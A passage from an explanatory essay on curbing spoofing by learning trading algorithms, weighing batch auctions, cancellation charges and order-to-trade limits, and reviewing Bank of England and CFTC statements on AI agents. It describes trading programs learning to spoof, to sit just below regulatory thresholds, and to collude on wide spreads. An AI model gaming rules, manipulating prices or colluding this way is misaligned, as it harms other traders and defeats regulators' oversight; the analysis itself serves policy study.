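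An exchange could discourage spoofing by replacing continuous trading with batch auctions, in which it collects orders for a short time, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. If traders cannot see each other's orders until the auction takes place, a spoofer who cancels beforehand misleads nobody, and one who leaves the order in may have to trade. But everyone else also loses the information in the order book. If the exchange displays unfilled orders between auctions to restore some of that information, spoofers can use displayed orders to mislead other traders again.

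Batch auctions would do less to protect benchmarks, because many exchanges already set their closing prices by auction and a large enough purchase still raises the price. Batch auctions also would not stop dealers from learning to quote wide spreads.

An exchange could also charge for cancelled orders, which is a particularly attractive option for learning programs. A firm must include exchange fees to estimate its profit realistically, so the charge, unlike a fine, would probably enter the program's reward without any prompting.

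The difficulty is that market makers cancel far more orders than spoofers. Take the market maker who earns $4 by buying 200 shares and selling them two cents higher, and suppose that she cancels nine orders of that size for every one that fills. Compare her with the spoofer who gains $10 on the sale of 300 shares by displaying a bid for 5,000 and then cancelling it:

| | Market maker | Spoofer |
|---|---|---|
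| Gain before charges | $4 | $10 |
| Orders cancelled | 18 | 1 |
| Shares cancelled | 3,600 | 5,000 |
| Charge per order that removes the gain | $0.22 | $10 |
| Charge per share that removes the gain | 0.11 cents | 0.20 cents |
| Shares cancelled for each share traded | 9 | 17 |

A flat charge per order would drive out the market maker long before it deterred the spoofer. A charge per share would be much better targeted but would still harm the market maker first. Charging only traders who cancel more than, say, twelve shares for each one they trade would penalize the spoofer without affecting the market maker. EU law already requires trading venues to limit the ratio of unfilled orders to trades.

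A learning algorithm would stay just below such a threshold. This spoofer could display a bid for 3,500 shares instead of 5,000, or make a few more genuine trades. The threshold would still do some good, because smaller bids should mislead fewer people. But it would also have to allow for every honest strategy in the market. A market maker in a volatile share may need to cancel orders for thirty shares for each one she trades, because prices move so often.

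### Official positions in 2025 and 2026

British officials have been unusually willing to discuss trading agents in public, mostly as a threat to financial stability. According to Commons, Hall told MPs in October 2025 that if the Bank of England became concerned, it would usually speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the authorities of waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this accusation in April and cited its simulations of how AI agents might trade, in which it would look especially for herding.

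The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability went further on 30 June, saying in *Agents of change* that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Breeden, 2026). Breeden said that having a person approve everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic, and suggested that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed.

In the speech, Breeden proposed no rule and did not say who should be liable when an agent manipulates a price. *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, a Reuters report by Seers, nevertheless treated the speech as a potential change of policy. The law firm Burges Salmon compared it with a speech from the FCA and thought the regulators had clarified their message without changing anything specific. In the United States, CFTC staff had been similarly cautious in a December 2024 advisory,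 which reminded firms of their existing obligations when they use AI.

Breeden raised two technical safeguards. One is a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash, but it would do little against a program that moves one closing price by two cents. The other is to also train the agents to pursue public policy objectives. For manipulation, this would resemble Byrd's guided reward and depend just as much on reliable detection.

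In November, Hall warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or to each other, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

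Hall's earlier warning to trading managers applies least to collusion. Programs that separately learn to keep their spreads wide have probably broken no rule, so unless the law changes, their managers are not liable for a breach.
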